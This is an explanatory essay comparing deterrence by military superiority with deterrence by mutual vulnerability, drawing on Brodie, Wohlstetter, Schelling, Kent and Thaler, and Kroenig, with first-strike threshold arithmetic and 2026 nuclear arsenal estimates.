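# Deterrence by military superiority and deterrence by mutual vulnerability when one side gains a decisive technological edge

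## What deterrence is and what counts as a decisive edge

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Two theories of military deterrence disagree about whether a rival is less dangerous when it is weaker than the defender or when neither side can escape destruction. Supporters of superiority argue that a state will not start a war if it expects to lose or to suffer much more than its opponent. Supporters of mutual vulnerability argue that a weak state has reason to be afraid, and that a frightened state with nuclear weapons may fire them before it loses them. They prefer that each side be able to destroy the other even after being attacked first, a condition also known as mutual assured destruction.

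Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, had to defend the idea of mutual vulnerability before the Senate. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the idea, recounts this in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). McNamara told the senators that the United States was building nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and that he was pleased the Soviet Union was doing the same. Some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy whose weapons the United States could destroy. He answered that Soviet leaders could not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to an American attack. In 1955, by contrast, a panel of President Eisenhower's scientific advisers, led by MIT president James Killian, had urged the United States to stay ahead and delay a mutual stalemate for as long as technology allowed.

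### Deterring and compelling

A defender can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening painful retaliation. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, relied on it in August 2026 when he said that the consequences of a mass nuclear strike on the United States would deter any country able to launch one (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, 2026). Denial means making the attack likely to fail. An island that lines its beaches with mines and anti-ship missiles deters by denial, since an invader who expects to lose the fleet has no reason to attack.

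Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival do something or stop something it is already doing. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that the United States and Israel have tried to coerce Iran into negotiating away its nuclear programme, so far without success. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues that the weapons and resolve that are enough to deter are not automatically enough to compel, and accuses advocates of superiority of conflating deterrence with compellence. Preble and Ruiz instead recommend sufficiency, meaning a force that can survive any attack and still inflict unacceptable retaliation.

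Preble and Ruiz deliberately confine their argument to "simple" deterrence, which protects a state's own homeland from nuclear attack. Few people doubt that a state would retaliate for such an attack. Extended deterrence also covers allies, and the United States practises it by keeping an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe. A threat to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf is much harder to make believable, because an American president might not accept losing Boston to avenge Berlin. Preble and Ruiz themselves say this doubt drove much of American nuclear strategy in the Cold War, so their case against superiority leaves out the task for which many strategists wanted it. The doubt persists, and in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby (2026) warned an audience at the National War College that an opponent fighting close to its own territory may see higher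 stakes in the fight than Americans do.

### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack on a rival's nuclear forces before the rival has used them. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how American bombers would fare in one. According to Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson, Wohlstetter calculated that 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47s that the Air Force planned to move to overseas bases when war threatened.

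The remedy is second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times so that no attack on British soil could destroy its ability to retaliate. In *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the submarine carries about 40 warheads. They add that a submarine that hides well makes a good second-strike weapon, but one that patrols close to another country's coast is also suited to a first strike, because it can hit targets there much faster than a land-based missile could.

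Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons and command systems instead of its cities. William Borden made the case for it in 1946, in a book that imagined nuclear war as a duel between air bases. He argued that an attacker with the advantage of surprise should use it against the enemy's bombers, because the cities could be attacked later. Bernard Brodie, writing the same year, saw the bomb as a threat to cities and thought its main use was to avert war by making retaliation certain. Damage limitation is the wider aim of reducing the harm a rival can inflict, by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. Golden Dome, the missile defence project that President Trump announced in January 2025, is meant to intercept missiles.

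Crisis stability means that neither side would gain enough from striking first in a crisis to be tempted to do so. Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, are the standard example of a weapon that weakens it. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire all 100 missiles to destroy 50 silos, which leaves it with none while the other side still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 80. The side that waits then risks losing all its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda note that leaders may feel pressed to launch early for this reason.

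An attack under such pressure would be preemptive, meaning that the attacker strikes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Eisenhower had preemption in mind when he told his military advisers to get the bombers into the air at the first notice of hostile Soviet action. In a preventive attack, the attacker strikes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. American officials of the 1950s treated the two kinds of attack differently. NSC-68, a founding policy paper of the Cold War, ruled out preventive war as "generally unacceptable to Americans", but the war plans included preemption.

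### Three sizes of edge

A decisive edge is a technological lead that would let its holder defeat or disarm a rival while taking only losses it would accept. Much of the argument about such leads goes wrong because people use the same word for advantages of very different sizes.

The smallest kind of edge is a battlefield edge, which lets its holder win fights between conventional forces. The Soviet Union and its allies had one in Europe in the 1950s, at least in numbers, and Eisenhower planned to offset it with nuclear weapons. A battlefield edge over a nuclear-armed rival is usually limited in this way, because the losing side can turn to its nuclear weapons. But conventional attacks can also threaten nuclear forces. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that probably also have nuclear roles. China has about 300 launchers for its DF-26 missile,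 and Kristensen and Korda estimate that roughly a third of them have nuclear missions. An enemy hunting the conventional launchers could easily destroy the nuclear ones too. A state under such an attack might not be able to tell a battlefield campaign from an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

A damage-limiting edge lets its holder come out of a nuclear war badly hurt but in much better shape than its rival. Killian's panel expected the United States to have such an edge in the late 1950s and to emerge from a war as a "battered victor" even after a Soviet surprise attack. Whether the edge is decisive depends on how much damage the holder's leaders would accept, which is a political judgment.

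Only a disarming edge completely removes a rival's ability to retaliate. It is easy to underestimate the gap between limiting damage and disarming. If a rival has 600 warheads ready to fire, and a first strike and missile defences together stop 90 percent of them, 60 still arrive. If they stop 99 percent, 6 arrive, which could mean six ruined cities. Even in Wohlstetter's alarming figures for the B-47s, 15 to 25 percent of those bombers would have survived, so the attack alone would not have disarmed the United States.

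Whether a lead in one technology is decisive depends on what it lets the holder do to the rival's forces. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, points out that by 1980 the United States thoroughly dominated the military uses of space, and that its dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War. He takes this as evidence that competing was "hardly futile". Competing may well have been worthwhile, but a lead in satellites and submarines does not establish how many Soviet warheads would have got through.

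### Held, expected or only believed in

Timing and perception matter as much as size. In 1953 the United States already had an edge, with 1,169 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 120. An edge can also be expected, either by the state that will gain it or by its rival. Killian's panel predicted that the United States alone would have large numbers of multimegaton weapons from 1956 or 1957 until some time between 1958 and 1960. The Soviet Union would then acquire them too, and who gained from that would depend on whether American defences improved first. From the mid-1960s neither side would be able to win, whoever struck first. The panel called this last stage one of "instability" and advised the government to study how to make the best use of the years of American advantage before they ended. A state that expects to lose its edge has a reason to act quickly, as does a state whose rival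 is about to gain one.

People can believe in an edge that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" figured in John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. Yet Long describes the Soviet strategic force of 1962 as small and woefully easy to destroy. The risk of war depends on what each government thinks the other could do to it, and their assessments may differ.

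### From American monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it kept a large lead in numbers for years afterwards, but its officials did not feel safe. American bombers were crowded together, as many as 130 to a base, and most of the sites that stored their bombs were on the same bases. Gerson, in Colby and Gerson, shows that this vulnerability pushed Eisenhower's government towards preemption, because bombers that might not survive a Soviet attack had to take off before it landed. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, which both sides were developing, threatened to make the problem worse.

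The United States responded by building forces that an attack could not destroy. It kept part of its bomber fleet in the air, gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and turned to quick-firing Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union followed, and by the end of the 1960s, as Long notes, it had roughly equal numbers and its forces were much harder to destroy. In 1972 the two governments accepted, at least on paper, that each could destroy the other, and signed a treaty that all but banned defences against ballistic missiles. They reasoned that a state with good defences might feel free to strike first.

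### Where things stand in late 2026

That Cold War treaty structure is now gone. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House points to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries that the US arsenal might be too small given China's build-up. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from the week the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After that period had passed, at the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

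In May the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed final document for the third time running. Under the treaty, most states forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. In November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

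Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 bear out the difference in size:

| State | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
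| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These numbers are less certain than they look. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 600 warheads for China. New START required the United States and Russia to declare their strategic deployments. Now that the treaty is gone, outsiders cannot check their estimates against those declarations, which leaves more room for mistaken beliefs that one side has an edge. The United States and Russia can also deploy more warheads quickly. The United States, for example, puts one warhead on each of its 400 Minuteman missiles and holds another 400 warheads for them in storage.

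China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, so Perry World House's description of the three as nuclear "peers" fits China's launchers better than its warheads.

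Analysts disagree about the purpose of China's nuclear build-up. Zhang finds no sprint to parity in Chinese sources, and finds instead that the size of the force depends on whom the leadership sees as its main adversary. Kristensen and Korda think China is probably trying to strengthen its second-strike capability by deploying warheads in peacetime for the first time and building an early-warning system. McNamara's reasoning implies that the United States should welcome a stronger Chinese second-strike capability. A bipartisan commission of Congress concluded in 2023 that the United States needed a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both" to face both Russia and China.

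## The case for mutual vulnerability

The commission assumed that the size and make-up of a nuclear force affect how well it deters. Bernard Brodie had questioned this before any second country had the bomb. Brodie (1946) argued in *Implications for Military Policy* that a state which must fear retaliation gains little by attacking first, since it would lose its own cities within hours or days of destroying its opponent's. The damage would be far worse than Germany had just suffered, and no victory would be worth it. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter. Brodie concluded that it would make "relatively little difference if one power had more bombs" than the other.

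Brodie's claim about numbers holds only once each side can retaliate. He expected the bomb to encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of retaliation, so he thought a government's first task was to make sure it could hit back after an attack. He particularly feared that one state would gain a monopoly by secretly breaking an international ban on the bomb. He also thought that a big lead in aircraft or rockets could matter until both sides reached a certain common level. A retrospective from the Hoover Institution objects that he generalised from two flimsy, unprepared cities, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little damage to a hardened target. Hydrogen bombs have since weakened this objection for cities. It still applies to missile silos, but hardened silos support his argument because they make retaliation more likely.

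### A force that can strike second

Albert Wohlstetter, who had found the B-47 bases easy to destroy, thought that most people had become too comfortable with this idea. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), he disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that only a madman would attack the United States even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving such a missile attack at about one in a million, even if the Air Force kept all ten in very strong shelters at separate sites.

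He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A weapon that clears one hurdle easily may fail at another. Polaris submarines were hard to find, but an enemy could jam their communications or destroy the centres that sent their orders. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if they had no shelters, but that it would take about sixty if they had good blast shelters.

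Matching the enemy's weapons meets none of these requirements. Wohlstetter calculated that a single missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy a squadron of heavy bombers that, with its tankers, cost about $500 million over five years. Buying more unprotected bombers would therefore cost far more than the missiles needed to destroy them. He made the same objection to the American plan to answer Soviet rockets by stationing Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where the Soviets could easily attack them.

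People who think a small force is enough can't easily claim Wohlstetter's support. The editor of *Air Force* magazine reprinted his essay as a rebuttal of "minimum deterrence" and concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming. Wohlstetter himself wanted to do more to protect American cities in case deterrence failed. He contributed to the case for mutual vulnerability by offering a better way to measure a force, which was to count the weapons that would survive an attack and reach their targets.

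Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, also measured a force by how much of it would survive an attack. If the other side will strike first, 200 bombers that are safe may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. He called a balance stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. It follows that a weapon able to hurt only people is defensive, since it gives its owner no reason to strike first, while a weapon that can destroy missiles and bombers makes striking first tempting.

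It also follows that larger arsenals can be safer. If a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, an attacker must leave it with fewer than that. When each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200. It needs more than 800 against 400, because it must fire twice at each, and more than 2,400 against 800. Schelling assumed that the attacker could not see which missiles it had already destroyed. If it could, the last figure would fall to about 1,400, because it would no longer waste shots on destroyed missiles. An attacker with this surveillance advantage would therefore need about 1,000 fewer missiles.

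### Why a further advantage buys little

The American political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser helped turn these arguments into the theory of the nuclear revolution, a general account of world politics. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a 2023 review of four books that attack the theory, traces it to the premise that neither side can win a war if both can retaliate after a first strike. Past a certain level of destruction, a state cannot hope to come out noticeably better than its enemy. If 100 warheads would wreck a country, it gains almost nothing from a better first strike that leaves its rival with 500 warheads instead of 1,000.

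Jervis added that when neither side can win by force, the outcome of a dispute depends on who cares more, which usually favours the state defending what it already has. States then have much less to gain from arms races and preventive wars. Waltz went furthest and was ready to welcome the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Glaser argued in *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990) that the United States could not reduce Soviet retaliation enough to matter, and that trying to do so would make the Soviet Union less secure and more dangerous.

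An American study from the 1960s supports the claim that such efforts fail. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year comparing every means of limiting damage to the United States, from missile defences to fallout shelters. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of these measures with a larger attack, and for less money. That finding would no longer hold if a new technology made it cheaper to stop warheads than to add them.

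### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Mutual vulnerability is also supposed to calm both sides in a crisis. Schelling explained why with a story about a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot in self-defence, because he thinks the other is about to shoot or because he thinks the other expects him to.

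It seems natural that such fears should multiply until somebody fires. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two players who calculate correctly. He first tried writing down the whole chain of probabilities (the chance that he wants to attack, the chance that he thinks I do, and so on) but found that every link needed a fresh guess. So he set up a game instead. These are the payoffs to one side, and the other side's are the same:

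| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 1 | −0.5 |
| This side attacks | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides, but each has a fixed chance of attacking anyway, through a mistake, irrationality or a secret preference for war. Both sides know this chance.

Suppose the chance that the other side attacks is 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so waiting is better. If the chance is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so attacking is better. The two are equal at 0.5. In general, if a successful surprise is worth *h* and being surprised is worth −*h*, attacking is better when the chance is above 1 − *h*. An edge that raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower this threshold from 0.5 to 0.2.

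In this game, the chance of war either stays where it started or jumps to certainty, rather than growing as each side's fear feeds the other's. If both sides are below the threshold, each can see that the other has no good reason to attack, and can see that the other sees this too, so neither has anything to fear. If one side is above it, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too.

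Schelling got his spiral only by changing the assumptions. A nervous householder becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, which frightens the burglar. A calm government can behave in much the same way if its warning system is imperfect. Its officers must decide how much evidence they need before they treat a radar blip as a bomber rather than a seagull, and they accept less when they fear an attack more. This makes them more likely to start a war over a false alarm, which gives the other side a reason to accept less evidence too. Both would be safer if both demanded more, but neither can check how the other will interpret its radar in an emergency.

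Schelling showed that a state can gain from being unable to surprise its enemy, since the enemy then has less reason to attack in self-defence. This result bears directly on technological leads. The state should, if it can, improve the enemy's warning system at its own expense or visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

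### How an edge lowers the threshold

In a simpler version of the comparison, a state loses F if it strikes first and S if its enemy does. We assume for now that it loses nothing if neither attacks. If the state waits, its expected loss is S multiplied by *p*, the chance that the enemy attacks. The state therefore prefers to strike when *p* is greater than F/S.

Under mutual vulnerability, a state loses nearly as much if it strikes first (F) as if it is struck first (S). If F is 90 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.9, so leaders would have to be about 90% sure that an attack was coming before it made sense to strike. If the state then gains an edge that cuts F to 20 and S to 60, it is better off whoever strikes first, as supporters of superiority point out. But its threshold falls to about 0.33, so a one-in-three chance of attack is enough for a first strike to make sense. The weaker side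 can make the same calculation, so it raises its own estimate of being attacked and may put its forces on hair-trigger alert or consider striking first itself.

The temptation to strike first depends on the ratio of F to S, which a technological edge need not change. If better shelters cut F to 54 and S to 60, the state is much safer, but its threshold is still 0.9. An edge is dangerous if it helps its holder mainly when the holder strikes first.

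The assumption that a state loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes is often wrong. Wohlstetter described deterrence as "a matter of comparative risks." He argued that Soviet leaders who faced disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt in Eastern Europe that might spread, could see a surprise attack as the smaller risk. If a state expects to lose N even without a nuclear war, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). With F at 20 and S at 60, an N of 10 lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.2. Models of preventive war deal with the related case in which a state loses by waiting because its rival is growing stronger.

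### Kent and Thaler's stability index

Kent later took up the same comparison at RAND with Randall DeValk and David Thaler. In his RAND memoir, he described his unease with the usual test of deterrence, which was whether the Soviet Union would lose more by attacking than by leaving things as they were. He thought that in a crisis, Soviet leaders would compare what they would lose by striking first with what they would lose by striking second, multiplying the second loss by the chance that the United States would strike first. American leaders would make the same comparison. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) proposed a measure of what they called first-strike stability, the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves. The measure took account of both sides' motives for striking first.

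To turn this into a number, Kent and Thaler defined each side's cost as

C = D(self) + 0.3 × [1 − D(other)]

where D is the share of a country's people, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad that the war destroys. A side's cost rises with the damage it suffers and, at a lower rate, with the damage it fails to inflict. The weight of 0.3 was their choice. If a war destroys 70 percent of each country, each side's cost is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

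They then divided each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, and multiplied the two ratios:

Index = [C(first)/C(second)] for the United States × [C(first)/C(second)] for the Soviet Union

Each ratio corresponds to F/S, so the index is the product of the two thresholds. It equals 1 when neither side gains anything by going first, and 0 when one side could escape all cost by doing so.

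The formula also shows how an edge affects the weaker side. Suppose the weaker state will lose everything whoever strikes first. It can destroy 80 percent of its rival by striking first, but if it is struck first, it loses its weapons and destroys nothing. Its costs in the two cases are 1.06 and 1.30, so its threshold is about 0.82. It has some reason to use its weapons before it loses them, but it would have to think an attack very likely. The leader's threshold is far lower, at 0.33, so in this example, at least, the side with the edge has most of the new temptation to strike first.

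Kent and his colleagues did not find American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s especially unstable, because each side had enough weapons that could survive an attack. Cutting the number of weapons did little to raise their stability index and could lower it, for example if a treaty reduced the number of missile submarines without requiring a larger share of them to be at sea. Sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert during a crisis raised the index, though many people thought such steps made war more likely. The index cannot settle that disagreement because Kent deliberately left out stress, bad information and misread intentions. For example, an alert that makes bombers safer may look like preparation for an attack.

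Leaving bombers aside, missile defences in one of Kent's examples keep the Soviet Union unharmed only if it strikes first. Each side can intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys enough land-based American missiles to leave only 3,800 American warheads, and its defences can stop them all. If it waits, it could face 5,000, of which 1,200 would get through. The United States has fewer warheads that can destroy silos, so striking first would not protect it in the same way.

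When Kent and Thaler calculated the index for many combinations of defences, they found a "sinkhole" of instability at middling levels, where each side could intercept a few thousand warheads. Defences of that size can't stop a full attack but may stop retaliation with the warheads that survive a first strike. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that nationwide defences would generally erode stability, although a thin defence against accidental launches or smaller nuclear powers might not. Kent once showed the chart to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the middle, where stability was lowest.

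The chart also shows fairly high stability when only one side had very strong defences, which supporters of mutual vulnerability may find uncomfortable. The protected side would suffer little and the unprotected side terribly no matter who struck first, so neither had reason to rush to attack. By this measure, a large enough superiority can be as stable as mutual vulnerability. But a state building up its defences may pass through the sinkhole before it reaches that level.

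These scores depend on choices that nobody can prove right. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, points out that the damage a state suffers and the damage it fails to inflict have no common unit, so adding them is a convenience. An analyst could also use the difference between the costs of striking first and striking second, which usually gives similar results, or the cost of striking second alone, which some Russian analysts preferred and which gives very different results. Canavan's calculations still confirm the danger of putting several warheads on one missile. With 1,000 missiles on each side, one side's ratio of the two costs was about 1 for missiles with one warhead and about 0.6 for missiles with three.

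### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A common objection is that the theory depends on a threat no sane leader would carry out. Retaliation can't bring back a destroyed city, and if the attacker has held weapons in reserve, it may lead the attacker to destroy the cities that are left. Brodie's reply is that an attacker only has to believe there is a good chance of retaliation, because few would risk their country on the hope that it won't come. This is fairly convincing for an attack on the homeland but much weaker for extended deterrence.

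Schelling argued that a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still credibly enter a confrontation that might get out of hand. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." A confrontation can get out of hand because governments in a crisis act on poor evidence, and their decisions may depend on who happens to be in the room.

The historian Francis Gavin thinks this answer undermines the rest of Schelling's work. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) describes a memo by Schelling that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" rather than to win the battle. This could include a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that the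 Soviets might answer three American weapons with six, that the Americans would then reply with twelve, and that somebody would eventually decide to take the advantages of a full first strike. Around the same time, Schelling was co-writing a book on how arms control could make both sides' forces less likely to start an unwanted war.

Gavin is right that the two projects conflict. A government that exploits the risk of losing control needs that risk to be real, and safer forces and better warning reduce it. *Just Like Yesterday?* finds the same tension within the theory, since war becomes more likely if both sides take risks to show their resolve. Gavin attributes the contradiction to American aims. The United States wanted to protect Western Europe against larger conventional armies and keep West Germany from building its own bomb, and accepting mutual vulnerability made both harder. This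 explains why a state with allies to defend might refuse to settle for mutual vulnerability, but it doesn't show that mutual vulnerability fails to protect a homeland.

### Smaller wars and political causes

According to the stability-instability paradox, stability between nuclear forces may permit more fighting below the nuclear level. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to fight a conventional one. India's attacks on Pakistani bases in May 2025 fit the paradox. The longer record fits it less well, because conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have been very rare, and even critics of the nuclear revolution accept that fear of escalation helps to explain this. But that fear restrains leaders only while they doubt that a small war will stay small, so mutual vulnerability can't completely rule out nuclear war and still prevent every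 smaller war through fear of it.

Gavin also doubts that wars begin in the way Schelling feared. He argues that surprise attacks unconnected to a political dispute are extremely rare, and that even Pearl Harbor followed American demands on Japan that all sides knew made war likely. Brodie had similarly expected any nuclear attack to follow obvious hostility. This weakens the model as an account of why crises happen, but it weakens the threshold argument less, because a political crisis would raise each side's estimate of *p*. The simple model also leaves out choices other than striking or waiting, such as making concessions or moving weapons to safety.

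### What the theory predicts when an edge appears

If an edge leaves both sides able to retaliate, the theory predicts little change in the danger of nuclear war. A state with better tanks or twice as many warheads would still face ruin in a nuclear war, no matter who struck first, so its threshold would stay near 1. It might win a conventional war it would otherwise have lost, and the stability-instability paradox suggests that it might be more willing to fight one.

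An edge that threatens second-strike forces, such as the ability to find submarines or mobile missiles, is different because it reduces the leading state's losses from striking first by much more than its losses from waiting. Its rival will probably respond before the new capability is complete, by spreading its weapons out, adding more or becoming willing to launch on weaker evidence of an attack. More weapons and better hiding places would restore the balance, while a quicker launch would raise the risk of war by false alarm. Schelling would advise the leading state not to threaten the rival's retaliatory force, and to make that restraint visible to the rival.

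Supporters of the theory disagree about how often such an edge will appear. Jervis and Waltz thought mutual vulnerability was very hard to undo once both sides had it. Wohlstetter thought maintaining it took constant work because the technology kept changing. The critics in *Just Like Yesterday?* point to improvements in accuracy and sensors that have made some forces easier to destroy.

How an edge protects its holder also matters. A state that could disarm its rival only by striking first would have a strong incentive to attack early in a crisis, and Kent and Thaler's index of first-strike stability would fall towards 0. If near-perfect defences protected the state whoever struck first, the index would stay high, because the state would lose little by waiting. But it would also have little reason to fear retaliation, and Brodie expected a state in that position to be more aggressive.

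## The case for superiority

Brodie worried that a state with no need to fear retaliation would become aggressive. Supporters of superiority think the same freedom from fear can protect other countries. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can more safely stand by its allies in a dangerous dispute, and a rival that expects this may decide not to start one. In 1980 the American strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that a good offensive strategy combined with homeland defences should hold American casualties to about 20 million, and that this would make American threats easier to believe. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, quotes them at the top of *The Logic of Nuclear Superiority* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018), his sceptical review of the most explicit recent book in favour of superiority.

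That book is *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* by Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University. Kroenig starts from the puzzle of why the United States built thousands of nuclear weapons, and planned to use many of them against Soviet weapons, when a few dozen on submarines would have been enough to retaliate. Jervis, who called his own book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, thought American officials had misunderstood the nuclear age, but Kroenig thinks they understood it better than the professors did.

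### A contest in taking risks

*Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019) contains three reviews of Kroenig's book and his reply, which sums up what he calls superiority-brinkmanship synthesis theory. Kroenig accepts much of the theory he is attacking. He agrees that states are reluctant to attack a country that can retaliate, and he agrees with Schelling that nuclear-armed states therefore settle disputes by brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk that events will get out of hand and the side willing to run the greater risk wins. Earlier theorists of brinkmanship held that this willingness depends on how much each side cares about the dispute, not on the nuclear balance. Kroenig adds that a state also considers how badly it would come out of the war it is risking.

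Some simple arithmetic shows why this should matter. Suppose a state gains G if it stands firm and gets its way, loses C if the crisis ends in nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down. If standing firm carries a risk *r* of war, it is worth (1 − *r*) × G − *r* × C. This is better than backing down as long as

*r* < G/(G + C)

so G/(G + C) is the most risk the state will accept. With 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose, the limit is about 1 percent. If damage limitation cuts the loss to 100, it rises to about 9 percent.

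| Gain from standing firm (G) | Loss in a nuclear war (C) | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Suppose the risk climbs during a crisis as forces go on alert and ships move closer together. If both sides have 10 at stake but only one has cut its loss to 100, the other backs down when the risk passes 1 percent. The better-armed side wins while the risk is still well below its own limit. A rival that can work this out in advance will not start the crisis.

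The limit depends only on the ratio of C to G, so cutting the loss to a tenth has the same effect as caring ten times as much. Jervis argued that the side that cares more will usually win. In Kroenig's theory, the side that cares less can make up the difference if it can cut its losses far enough.

A higher limit also lets a state run a greater risk of war. Glaser notes in his review that Robert Powell, whose models of brinkmanship Kroenig builds on, warned in 2003 that a less vulnerable United States might press harder in crises and so become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack. In the example, a state that went up to its limit would run a 9 percent risk of war instead of 1 percent. Its own expected loss would hardly change (about 9 instead of 10), but everyone else would face nine times the danger.

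### Thirty allies

The argument is strongest for extended deterrence. When a state's own existence is at stake, G may be as large as C, and the state will accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If it is defending an ally worth only 10 to it and its own cities are fully exposed, it will accept at most 1 percent, and a rival that cares slightly more can outlast it.

Kroenig points out that the United States has promised to defend more than thirty allies. It must therefore be ready every day for up to thirty of these contests, such as one with Russia over Estonia or with China over Japan. In his view no other nuclear power has taken on such a task, which would explain why American governments wanted much more than a second-strike force. He also argues that threatening to slaughter civilians would violate the law of armed conflict, while aiming at an enemy's nuclear forces is consistent with it.

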